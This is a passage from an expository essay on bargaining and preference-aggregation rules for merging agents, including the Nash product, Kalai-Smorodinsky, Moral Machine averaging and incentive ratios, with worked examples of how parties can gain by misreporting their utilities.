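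Below a probability of about 7%, the party's best report ranks option 2 below option 3, the one it hates. Under a cap on each number, a party never needs to lie in this way. A score voter in the same position can report (1, 0, 0), which hides the difference between options 2 and 3 without reversing it. So a variance limit that removes the incentive for shape claims can create an incentive for direction claims.

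The result can be very bad for almost everyone. Suppose half of a large group has utilities (5, 1, −6), the other half has (1, 5, −6), and both halves think option 3 has no chance of winning. One half reports (5.6, −5.6, 0) and the other reports (−5.6, 5.6, 0), so all three options get a total of 0. If a few more parties join who like option 3 best, it wins, although almost everyone thinks it is the worst. If everyone had reported honestly, it would have lost by a wide margin.

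Parties will often disagree about which options have a realistic chance of being chosen, because each knows different things about the others' goals and reports. A party can also gain by learning more than the rule assumes. Changing the limit cannot remove the problem entirely. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) traces a general conflict between efficiency and honesty in voting without payments to the incentive to exaggerate. In *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, Braverman (2021) has players spend tokens from a fixed budget to gain influence.

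### How much a liar needs to know

Two lines of research in fair division are about how easily an agent can find a profitable lie. Both concern the rule described earlier, which gives each indivisible item to whoever reports the highest value for it and limits each agent's total by requiring their values to add up to 1.

Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, call a lie an obvious manipulation if it improves either the agent's best or worst possible result across all the reports the others might make. An agent can spot such a lie without estimating how likely each of those reports is.

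With two agents, the normalised sum provably always allows an obvious manipulation. Suppose an agent values two items at 0.7 and 0.3. If it reports honestly, its rival might report 0.8 for the first item, leaving the agent with only the second, worth 0.3. If it reports (1, 0), it wins the first item unless its rival also reports 1. At least one of the two agents has an even chance or better of winning that tie, and for that agent the lie guarantees an expected value of at least 0.35.

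With three or more agents and a suitable tie-breaking rule, no obvious manipulation exists. Whatever an agent reports, the others might outbid it on every item, so its worst case is always zero. Its best case is to win everything except its least favourite item, and an honest agent gets this when all the others put their whole allowance on that item.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the raw sum also passes the test. Without normalisation, every agent might win everything it wants or nothing, so no lie can improve the best or worst case. But agents have a strong reason to exaggerate under the raw sum, as the bidding race showed. The test misses lies that help in cases between the two extremes.

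*It's Not All Black and White* instead measures a rule's RAT-degree, short for risk-avoiding truthfulness. This is the smallest number of other agents whose reports an agent may need to know before it has a lie that is both safe and profitable. A lie is safe if it never leaves the agent worse off than honesty would, and profitable if it sometimes leaves the agent better off. For a rule with n agents, the degree ranges from 0, when an agent can have such a lie without knowing any other agent's report, to n, when no lie is ever profitable.

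The raw sum has a degree of 0, even with a cap on each value, because an agent that reports the maximum for every item sometimes gets more and is never worse off. Normalisation raises the degree to 1 when there are at least three items, because an agent then needs to know one other agent's report to misreport safely.

For example, suppose an agent values three items at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and learns that a rival will report 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent can't win the second or third item honestly, so it loses nothing by moving its whole allowance to the first. If a third agent reports 0.6 for the first item, the original agent can win it only by lying. Two parties to a merger might easily know this much about each other, so a degree of 1 offers them little protection.

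### Averaging preferences in the Moral Machine

A limit on squares also appears in an analysis of a proposal to use AI to combine people's moral judgements. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Researchers later proposed estimating how much weight each participant gives to each feature of an outcome, then averaging each feature's weight across participants. The car would choose whichever outcome scored higher under the average weights.

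*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models this method mathematically. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone in a group has the same preferences. Each group reports a preference vector, an arrow whose direction shows how the group trades off the features. Every arrow has length 1, so the squares of its components add up to 1. The rule averages the arrows, weighted by group size, and each group wants the average to point as close as possible to its own true direction.

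Even when both groups are honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases. If it makes up 30% of the population and its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average points about 23° away from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23/90, or about 26%, of those cases. If the arrows are 150° apart, it wins only about 12%.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives some support for this from real data. Its voters are models of each country's Moral Machine answers. A single model trained on everyone's answers performed much like approval voting, which suggests that it favoured majority opinions.

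Lying makes the minority's position worse in Feffer and colleagues' model. They prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose its own report so that the average points exactly in the majority's true direction. In the example with a 30% minority at right angles, the majority cancels the minority's pull by tilting its report about 25° away from the minority, and the minority's share of disputed cases falls from 26% to zero. The minority's share is also zero in every equilibrium in which neither group randomises. If the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things, no such equilibrium exists, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

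The majority can do this because it is large. The argument for honesty under a limit on squares depends on each party having little influence and knowing nothing about the others' reports. Feffer and colleagues drop both assumptions. They also argue, informally, that the members of each group need not coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Their model includes no data on whether people would misreport, and real groups are less uniform than those in the model. But two AIs negotiating a merger would each have a large share of the weight and might know a lot about each other, so the model fits them better than it fits strangers answering an online survey.

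## How the Nash product cancels scale and sets the weights

Caps and normalisation put every report on a common scale before the merged agent adds them up. If the parties multiply their gains instead, they don't need a common scale. Nash (1950) derived this multiplication rule in *The Bargaining Problem* for two parties who can both gain by cooperating but want different deals.

If the parties fail to agree, each gets the utility of its disagreement point, d₁ or d₂. The Nash rule considers only outcomes that leave neither party worse off than this, and picks the one with the highest product of gains:

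(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose the first party multiplies its whole utility function by k. Its disagreement utility also becomes k times as large, so each outcome's product becomes

(ku₁ − kd₁) × (u₂ − d₂) = k × (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Every product grows by the same factor, so the same outcome still has the highest product. Adding a constant to the function changes nothing either, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

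Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and must agree with it on a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash rule maximizes the product t(1 − t), which gives t = 1/2. If the Union reports 2(1 − t) instead, maximizing the sum of the utilities would give a tariff of 0, but the Nash rule still gives 1/2.

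### Nash's axioms

Nash did not start from the product. He asked what a reasonable agreement should look like, and settled on four conditions:

- Efficiency: no other available outcome would make one party better off without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: if the available pairs of utilities look the same when the parties swap places, both parties gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function does not change the outcome.
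- Contraction independence: if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set of options, they still choose it after losing some of the others.

He proved that only the product rule meets all four. His proof first rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the highest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it into the highest-product outcome would push the product above 1. The available outcomes therefore all lie within a larger, symmetric set of outcomes whose gains add up to at most 2. Symmetry and efficiency select the point (1, 1) from that larger set. Since (1, 1) is also one of the available outcomes, contraction independence requires the parties to choose it from those too.

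Critics mostly attack contraction independence, since an option that the parties reject may still affect what seems fair. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes the condition and arrives at rules that also multiply utilities but calculate new weights for each outcome. The paper points out that the Nash rule gives the same answer whether or not we first divide each party's utility by its maximum, so the parties don't need to agree on a normalisation.

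### The weights behind the product

Nash's proof also connects the product to a weighted-sum merger. Let g₁ and g₂ be the parties' gains at the winning outcome. Dividing each utility function by its own gain puts that outcome at (1, 1), where the sum is as high as it can be. The Nash outcome therefore maximises

u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂,

which is a weighted sum in which each party's weight is one divided by its gain. With these weights, the two parties' weighted gains are also equal. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, credits Lloyd Shapley with introducing, in 1969, the weights that link the Nash rule to both adding utilities and equalising them.

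Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter nine objects but have no money. In the best trade, Bill gains 20 and gives up 8, for a net gain of 12, and Jack gains 9 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 5. The implied weights are 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. The table shows that an agent with these weights would make the same trade.

| Object | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack | Bill's value ÷ 12 | Jack's value ÷ 5 | Goes to |
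|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

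If Jack multiplies all his values by 20, a raw sum gives him all nine objects. Under the Nash rule, his reported gain from the same trade rises from 5 to 100, his weight falls from 1/5 to 1/100, and every entry in the last three columns stays the same. The scaling cancels out because the parties set the weights after seeing the reports.

The Nash rule also limits what a party can gain by claiming enormous prizes. Under a weighted sum, a large enough prize for the second party made the merged agent give up the first party's best outcome for a one-in-a-billion gamble. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss between that outcome and the gamble. A larger prize doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the second party's gain. Nash's proof assumes that utilities are bounded, and without a largest prize the product has no maximum. The parties therefore still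 need a ceiling on prizes, but raising it no longer reduces the first party's half chance of its best outcome.

### Ties on a straight frontier

The implied weights don't always single out the Nash outcome. Two linear parties reported values of 1 and 1.01 per galaxy in an earlier example, and the raw sum gave all 100 galaxies to the second. The product x × 1.01(100 − x) is highest at x = 50, so the Nash rule gives them 50 each. The implied weights are 1/50 and 1/50.5, and the weighted sum is

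x/50 + 1.01(100 − x)/50.5 = 2

for every x. An agent that only maximises this sum has no reason to prefer the even split, and a trivial difference in shipping costs could make it give everything to one party.

Some writers on AI mergers suggest drawing the weights at random. The parties bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw from it once, and build an agent that uses the weights drawn. Here the parties could toss a fair coin to decide whose weight to raise slightly. The winner would get all 100 galaxies, so each party would expect 50 before the toss.

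A party with linear utility should be content with that. In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Armstrong argues that utility already includes a party's aversion to risk, so the middle of a straight frontier is no better in expectation than an even chance of either end. But the loser gets nothing from the finished agent and has a strong incentive to back out after the toss, so the parties need a way to enforce the deal.

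An agent's indifference to how galaxies are divided can sometimes benefit both parties. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and each will yield two units of goods if given to one party but only one unit if given to the other. Each party is equally likely to be the one with the higher yield. With a fixed even split, each party expects 75 units. An agent that weights the parties equally waits to see which has the higher yield and gives that party every galaxy, so each expects 100.

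### Strength as exponents

Nash's symmetry condition treats the parties as equally strong. Kıbrıs notes that dropping it leaves a family of weighted Nash rules, which maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where the exponents add up to 1 and represent bargaining power. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a forum post, compares the exponents to shareholders' votes: a party with three votes has its gain multiplied in three times.

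Suppose two parties with 60–40 odds are dividing one unit of a resource, each has utility linear in its share, and both get nothing if they disagree. If x is the stronger party's share, the product x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4 is highest where 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), so the stronger party gets 0.6. A sum with the same weights is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest when the stronger party gets everything.

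*Respecting your Local Preferences* applies this to one person, two thirds of whom wants to save the world while one third wants to play video games. The larger part argues that it should get all the time because two thirds is more than one third. The two parts end up bargaining by Nash's rule instead. If each part valued every hour equally, they would split a 24-hour day into 16 hours for saving the world and 8 for video games.

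Under a weighted Nash rule, a party's implied weight is its exponent divided by its gain. For the linear parties, the weights are 0.6/0.6 and 0.4/0.4, which are equal. Parties with linear utility who want a 60–40 split should therefore give their merged agent equal weights, rather than 0.6 and 0.4, and a tie-breaking rule, such as a draw that the stronger party wins 60% of the time.

A party's strength can also affect the split through the disagreement point. Suppose a war would destroy half the resource and the first party would win the rest with probability 0.6. War is worth 0.3 to the first party and 0.2 to the second. With equal exponents, they split the 0.5 that peace saves equally, so the first party gets 0.55 and the second gets 0.45.

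### Claiming a better fallback

The Nash product cancels the scale of each party's reported utilities, but it still depends on how good a party says disagreement would be compared with the other outcomes. Two honest parties with linear utilities and nothing to fall back on each get half of the resource. If the first claims that disagreement would be worth 0.2 to it, the rule maximises (x − 0.2)(1 − x), where x is the first party's share, and gives it 0.6. A party gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its claimed fallback.

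If the second party retaliates by also claiming 0.2, each is back to half, and each still has a reason to claim more. But once the two claims add up to more than 1, no division satisfies both, and the parties get their true fallback of nothing. If the claims add up to exactly 1, each party gets what it claimed, and neither can do better by changing its claim alone. Since this is true of every pair of claims that adds up to 1, the parties may struggle to coordinate on one pair and may claim more than 1 in total.

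Nash avoided the problem by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Without that knowledge, a party's claim about its fallback is still easier to check than a claim about the scale of its utility, because the fallback depends partly on what the party owns and could achieve alone. The product also doesn't prevent a party from misreporting the shape of its utility function or which goods it prefers.

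Instead of lying, a party could improve its real fallback or threaten to make its rival's worse. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a family of bargaining rules, including Nash's, in which contests between two coalitions of the parties set the payoffs. Each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, so a party can gain in such a contest by harming its rival, even if it loses some utility itself.

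The parties must also agree on which outcome to treat as the result of failing to agree. Two AIs on the brink of war can estimate how the war would end, but a society planning its long-term future has no obvious equivalent. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) favours giving everyone a say, partly to avoid the risk that one mistaken moral theory controls everything. Suppose two moral views bargain over two policies. Compared with the present course, policy A is worth 3 to the first view and 9 to the second, while policy B is worth 5 and 6. Multiplying the two views' gains gives 27 for policy A and 30 for policy B, so the Nash product favours policy B.

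Suppose the gains are measured instead from a catastrophe that is 1,000 units below the present course on the first view and only 1 unit below it on the second. Policy A's product is then 1,003 × 10 = 10,030 and policy B's is 1,005 × 7 = 7,035, so policy A wins. The utilities of the two policies are the same as before on both views, so whoever chooses the baseline can decide the result.

### The geometric rationality debate

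Unlike a group that maximises a weighted sum, a group that maximises a product can violate the independence axiom, because mixing the same third gamble into two options may reverse its ranking of them. The researcher Scott Garrabrant defends such violations in a series of posts on "geometric rationality", named after the geometric mean, which is a root of a product.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* retells one of Garrabrant's examples, in which a married couple must choose a city. The husband prefers Boston and the wife prefers Atlanta. These numbers fit the story:

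| City | Husband's gain | Wife's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| San Francisco | 10 | 2 | 20 |

Between Boston and Atlanta, the couple chooses Boston. Then they learn that they have an 80% chance of being able to move to San Francisco, and must choose a backup. With Boston as the backup, the expected gains are 8.8 for the husband and 2 for the wife, and the product is 17.6. With Atlanta, the gains are 8.2 and 2.2, and the product is 18.04. The couple now prefers Atlanta, because the husband already gains so much from the chance of San Francisco that it seems fair to favour the wife if that move falls through.

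This looks exploitable. If San Francisco falls through, a bookmaker could offer to let the couple switch to Boston for a small fee, and a couple that recalculated from scratch would pay. Garrabrant answers that they should refuse and stick to the plan, which was fair to both of them across all the possibilities. But as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* observes, they then have to remember which plan they are following, and every new option might reverse their ranking of the old ones.

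Critics reply that the husband could compensate his wife for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than the plan does. But Garrabrant's example assumes there is no efficient way to compensate her. Other critics accept the Nash product as a way to settle disputes but deny that it represents what a group prefers.

Merging parties can avoid most of this dispute by using the product only once, to set the weights. The couple's plan has gains of 8.2 and 2.2, so the weights are 1/8.2 and 1/2.2. With these weights, Atlanta scores 1.49 and Boston 1.40. An agent that kept these weights would turn down the bookmaker without remembering the plan, and it would obey the independence axiom because it maximises a fixed sum. It would also apply the same weights to options that nobody foresaw, even if the result were very unfair.

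The order in which parties merge also affects their shares. Three equal parties with linear utilities who bargain together get a third of the resource each. If two of them merge first and bargain as one party, the third gets half. Giving the pair two votes restores the equal shares only if the pair has nothing to fall back on without the third party. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* attributes this to the fallback a group acquires once it forms, and concludes that a coalition of coalitions does not generally choose what its members would have chosen if they had all bargained together.

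### Whether the product has a meaning

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong complains that a product of utilities "makes no intrinsic sense at all". *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* compares it to multiplying Alice's income in dollars by Bob's income in yen. The product's unit is meaningless, but a higher income is still better in either currency, and you can find the maximum without an exchange rate.

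At the Nash outcome, no small change can raise one party's gain by 1% without lowering the other's by at least 1%. Someone who shares Armstrong's doubts could still ask why equal percentages should count equally. The best answer is probably that percentages don't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility.

Armstrong also objects that the Nash rule ignores power, and would treat a party's gains the same way even if that party controlled nothing. This is true if the exponents are equal, but the disagreement point protects what the stronger party already has. In Armstrong's example, the galactic republic would never have to give the slug more than the slug's leaf was worth to the republic.

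A more serious drawback is that the rule, like zero-one normalisation, discards true claims about intensity along with false ones, so a real utility monster gets no extra share.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests measuring gains in a shared resource that the parties can transfer to each other. Suppose Alice values a star at 30 hours of computing time, Bob values it at 100, and neither gets it unless they agree. If both value computing time linearly and have enough of it, the Nash rule gives Bob the star and transfers 50 of his hours to Alice, so each gains 50. Nash noted the same result for money. Bob's stronger desire now affects who gets the star, but exaggerating it would leave him worse off. If he claimed the star was worth 140 hours, he would have to give Alice 70, so he would do better to understate its value.

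But a party that owns nothing cannot pay, however great its need.

### Which rule people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements fit the sum or the product. They told participants that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants chose the "best compromise".

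In one scenario with three groups, proposal A cuts the cost of a visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the other two, while proposal B cuts it by $51 for all three. Proposal A has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but B has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose area represented the sum, a chart whose volume represented the product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers in cases where the two rules disagreed.

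| Charts shown | Chose the product's answer | Chose the sum's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |

The product won in every condition, even when the chart highlighted the sum. It also beat a rule that helps the worst-off group most, and it beat a sum with a penalty for inequality at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed. The answers without charts are less reliable, because when the sum and the product agreed, only 56 of 132 answers matched their shared choice, compared with the 44 expected from guessing.

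Moore and colleagues gave language models the same tasks, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, a 2023 model, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of cases where the rules agreed, GPT-4 did better than chance only when the prompt described the product. Smaller models were further from human judgements. These results are weak evidence about current models.

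The two rules disagree fairly rarely in existing datasets. Moore and colleagues found 89 disagreements among 12,600 Moral Machine cases, and 1,521 among 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action. In scenarios with random numbers between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed about 17% of the time.

The experiment supports the product as a way to balance groups whose benefits everyone can compare. All the participants were American adults, and the request for a "compromise" may have steered them towards equal outcomes. The three groups' benefits were in the same units and measured from the same baseline, and nobody could lie about them. A merger lacks those common units, and the experiment did not test whether people would still favour the product without them.

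## Misreporting under the Nash product and other bargaining rules

Under the Nash product, a party can still gain from shape claims and direction claims. When the parties divide a single resource that they all want more of, only shape claims can help. A party then does best by claiming that each further unit is worth as much to it as the last. This is the reverse of the lie that worked on a zero-to-one scale, where a party gained by pretending to be easy to satisfy.

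### Claiming linear utility

Suppose two parties divide one unit of a resource and get nothing if they disagree. The first reports a utility of xᵖ from a share x, with p between 0 and 1, and the second reports linear utility. The Nash product xᵖ(1 − x) is highest where p/x = 1/(1 − x), so the first party gets p/(1 + p). It gets 1/3 if it reports √x and 1/2 if it reports linear utility.

This happens because the Nash rule compares percentage gains. If a party reports utility r(x), a small increase in its share x raises its reported utility by a proportion r′(x)/r(x) per unit. For a linear report, this rate is 1/x. No concave report that starts at zero has a higher rate, because its slope at x is never more than its average slope up to x, which is r(x)/x. Since this holds at every possible division, a party that reports linear utility gets at least as much as it would with any other such report,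 whatever the other party reports. Claiming linear utility is therefore a dominant strategy.

As Kıbrıs recounts, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, meaning that the opponent's utility function becomes more concave but still ranks sure outcomes in the same order. Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) had already shown that if everyone knows how each party ranks the sure outcomes, each party's dominant strategy is to report the least concave utility function that fits its ranking. With one good, that function is linear, so both parties report linear utility and split the good equally.

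If both parties' true utility is √x, either could raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by lying alone, but if both lie, each still gets 1/2. If one party's true utility is √x and the other's is linear, honest reports give them 1/3 and 2/3, and they split equally if the first party lies. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that this favours the more risk-averse party, because a party whose utility is already linear cannot raise its share by lying.

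A party that claims to be sated never gets more than half if its partner's utility is linear. If the first party claims to be sated at s, the product is x(1 − x)/s until its share x reaches s. Dividing by s changes the product's height but not where it peaks, which is at 1/2, or at s if s is smaller. A party that claims to be sated at 0.9 therefore gets only 0.5.

These results assume that the rule divides the stock once. If a merged agent keeps using the report, it may later take gambles that the liar dislikes, as with other false claims about the shape of a utility function.

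### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule (1975), the best-known alternative to the Nash rule, is also unaffected by the scale of each party's utilities. It rescales them so that 0 is the party's utility at the disagreement point and 1 is its utility at the best outcome it could get without making the other party worse off than at disagreement. It then picks the efficient outcome at which both parties have the same rescaled utility.

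If the first party claims to be sated at s and its partner reports linear utility, the rule sets x/s equal to 1 − x, which gives the first party s/(1 + s). The table compares three rules when the partner reports linear utility.

| First party's claim | Zero-one sum | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Linear, sated at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Linear, sated at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
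| Linear, sated at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Linear throughout | tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A party again does best by claiming linear utility. On a zero-to-one scale, every other concave report lies above the straight line, which makes the party appear to need less of the resource to reach any given fraction of its maximum utility.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives parties that really are easy to satisfy a reason to lie that they don't have under the Nash rule. A party that wants only 0.3 of the stock gets the full 0.3 under the Nash rule if it is honest. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, honesty gets it only 0.23, because the rule doesn't give one party its best outcome while the other is far from its own. The party can get 0.3 by claiming to want 0.43.

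### Convex claims

A liar could also report a convex function such as x², as if each unit were worth more than the last. If the parties can only choose fixed divisions, the Nash rule then gives the liar 2/3 of the stock against a partner with linear utility. But if they can also use lotteries, a fair coin toss for the whole stock gives each party half of its reported maximum, for a product of 1/4. The best fixed division gives only 4/9 × 1/3 = 0.15. The rule therefore selects the coin toss, and the liar gets an even chance of everything. A party whose true utility is linear finds this exactly as good as half the stock, while one whose true utility is √x finds it much worse.

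The Nash rule also protects parties from each other's reports more generally. The chosen outcome always gives each of the two parties at least half the gain it reports for its favourite outcome among those that leave the other no worse off than disagreement. Nash's proof scales utilities so that the chosen outcome gives each party a gain of 1, and on that scale no available outcome gives the two a total gain of more than 2. Since the other party's gain can't be negative, a party's favourite gives it a gain of at most 2.

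Gómez uses this guarantee to study the case where parties may report convex utility functions and a coin toss decides whenever the reported Pareto frontier bends inward. Claiming linear utility is then no longer dominant, and any efficient division can be an equilibrium if both parties like it at least as much as the coin toss. If one party has utility √x and the other has linear utility, this covers every division that gives the first party between 1/4 and 1/2.

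The order of play now matters too. Suppose the linear party goes first and commits to a report on which three quarters of the stock is worth half as much as all of it. The guarantee then prevents the rule from giving it less than three quarters. The √x party must choose between a quarter of the stock and the coin toss, which it values equally, so a slightly smaller demand would secure its agreement. Moving first therefore raises the linear party's share from a half to nearly three quarters.

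### Two goods

With several goods, the parties can also misreport which ones they prefer. Suppose Alice and Bob divide one unit of energy and one unit of metal. Alice values all the energy at 9 and all the metal at 1, while Bob values them at 6 and 4. Both have linear utility, and each gets nothing without a deal.

If both are honest, Bob gets all the metal, since he cares more about it, and they share the energy. If Alice gets a share a of the energy, the product is 9a × (10 − 6a), which is highest at a = 5/6. Alice's utility is 7.5 and Bob's is 5. But Bob can do better by claiming to share Alice's tastes:

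| Bob's report (energy, metal) | Alice gets | Alice's true utility | Bob's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 (honest) | 0.83 energy | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| 7.5, 2.5 | 0.67 energy | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 8.9, 1.1 | 0.56 energy | 5.06 | 6.63 |
| 9.1, 0.9 | 0.44 energy, all the metal | 5.00 | 3.33 |

Prices help show why the lie works. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, note that when parties value divisible goods additively, the Nash outcome matches the equal-income market outcome. If Alice and Bob each have $1, honest reports lead to prices of $1.20 for the energy and $0.80 for the metal. When Bob reports 8.9 and 1.1, the prices become $1.78 and $0.22. He still gets all the metal, because Alice appears to want it even less than he does, but he pays much less for it and spends the savings on energy.

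Alice can't gain by lying in the same way. When both report honestly, Bob gets a utility of 5, which is half of the 10 he would get from everything, and the rule guarantees him that half whatever she reports. Alice gets 7.5, well above her own guaranteed half, and Bob takes that surplus from her by lying.

As the last row of the table shows, if Bob overshoots Alice's true ratio even slightly, the rule gives her the metal and he ends up worse off than if he had been honest. He therefore needs to know her preferences quite precisely. Suppose he thinks her values are equally likely to be 9 and 1 or 7 and 3. Claiming just under 9 for energy would give him about 6.67 in one case and 4.29 in the other, an average of 5.48. Claiming just under 7 would give him about 5.71 in both cases. Bob's uncertainty therefore reduces how much he lies but doesn't stop him from lying.

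### Equilibria with several goods

Suppose Alice and Bob both report 7.5 for energy and 2.5 for metal. All divisions that give each of them a bundle worth 5 at these values tie, and a tie-breaking rule could give Alice two thirds of the energy and Bob everything else. Each then has a true utility of 6. Neither can gain by changing only their own report, because the bargaining rule guarantees the other a bundle worth 5 at the reported values, and each already has their favorite among the bundles worth 5.

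The shared report works like a set of prices. Sobel proved in 1981 that, for a class of two-party rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, every constrained equal-income market outcome for the parties' true utilities is an equilibrium of the reporting game. In the example, the parties reach such an outcome if they both report the same value for energy, anywhere from 6 to 9, and assign the rest of the 10 to metal. As the shared value for energy rises from 6 to 9, Alice's utility falls from 7.5 to 5 and Bob's rises from 5 to 6.67.

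At prices of $7.50 and $2.50, with $5 to spend, Bob would like to buy two units of metal, but only one exists, so an ordinary market would not settle at those prices. It settles only at $6 and $4, which gives the same division as honest reports. The constrained definition also allows all the other outcomes, because it stops Bob from planning to buy more metal than there is.

Kıbrıs extended the theorem in ways that suit a merger better. Each party starts with its own goods, and its budget is their value at the shared prices, so a party that brings more can buy more. The extension covers any rule that is efficient and leaves no party worse off than it would be with its starting goods. When all parties report linear utilities in equilibrium, the result is always a constrained market outcome. With more than two parties, the proof also assumes that everyone prefers having some of every good to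 having none of one. The theorem doesn't cover the outcomes of equilibria with other kinds of reports, which Gómez notes also exist.

The theorem is also weaker for goods that the parties produce jointly and all benefit from, such as a shared defence system. Each party then has a personal price that sets its share of the cost, instead of one market price for everybody. Kıbrıs gives a two-party example in which an equilibrium outcome wastes resources, so that another plan would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The example uses an unnatural rule, under which a single report determines which party decides, but it proves that efficient rules don't guarantee efficient results when parties lie.

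### The incentive ratio

Equilibria describe what happens when every party lies strategically. To measure how much one party can gain by lying when the others are honest, computer scientists use the incentive ratio. This is the largest factor by which a party can multiply its true utility by lying while the other reports stay fixed. A ratio of 1 means that no party can gain by lying.

For two parties under the Nash rule, the ratio is at most 1.5, as long as neither can report a deal as worse than no deal. If both true utilities are rescaled so that the honest outcome is worth 1 to each party, they add up to at most 2 at every available outcome, including the one the lie produces. The same reasoning, applied to the outcome after the lie, shows that the honest party's gain at the honest outcome was at most twice its gain after the lie. The honest party therefore keeps at least 0.5, which leaves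 at most 1.5 for the liar. With n parties, a similar argument gives a limit of 2 − 1/n.

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) proved that the ratio never exceeds 2 when voters use the Nash rule to divide a budget among projects, even if they may report any concave utility function. Other rules do much worse. Under the egalitarian rule, which puts the worst-off voter first, the ratio grows with the number of projects. In one example, a voter likes projects b and c, which receive half the budget if the voter is honest. If the voter claims to like only b, the rule divides the budget evenly among a, b and c, so b and c together receive two thirds. In the paper's simulations of the Nash rule, some voter could gain by lying in almost every election, but never by much.

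Researchers first studied the ratio in Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed amounts of money report their preferences and a market maker sets prices that sell everything. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, give exact limits for three common kinds of utility function:

| Utility function | What it means | Largest gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Goods replace each other at a fixed rate | factor of 2 |
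| Leontief | Goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes | factor of 2 |
| Cobb-Douglas | The buyer spends a fixed share of its money on each good | factor of about 1.445 |

The worst case for linear utilities resembles Bob's lie on a smaller scale. A buyer with 1% of the money values two goods at 0.01 and 0.99, while a rich buyer values them at 0.0001 and 0.9999. If the poor buyer is honest, its utility is 0.01. If it copies the rich buyer's report, the first good becomes almost free. The poor buyer then gets all of that good, spends nearly all its money on the second, and has a utility of 0.0198.

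When goods can replace each other and utility scales with the size of the bundle, Chen and colleagues show that a buyer who misreports can multiply its utility by at most 2 minus its share of the money. A party with half the money can therefore gain at most 50%, and Bob's lie gains him about 33%. Small buyers have a higher limit, but they approach it only if they can buy most of some good that nobody else wants much. *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) proves that the possible gain shrinks as a buyer's largest share of any item shrinks, and disappears in very large markets, but this gives little protection in a merger of two or three parties.

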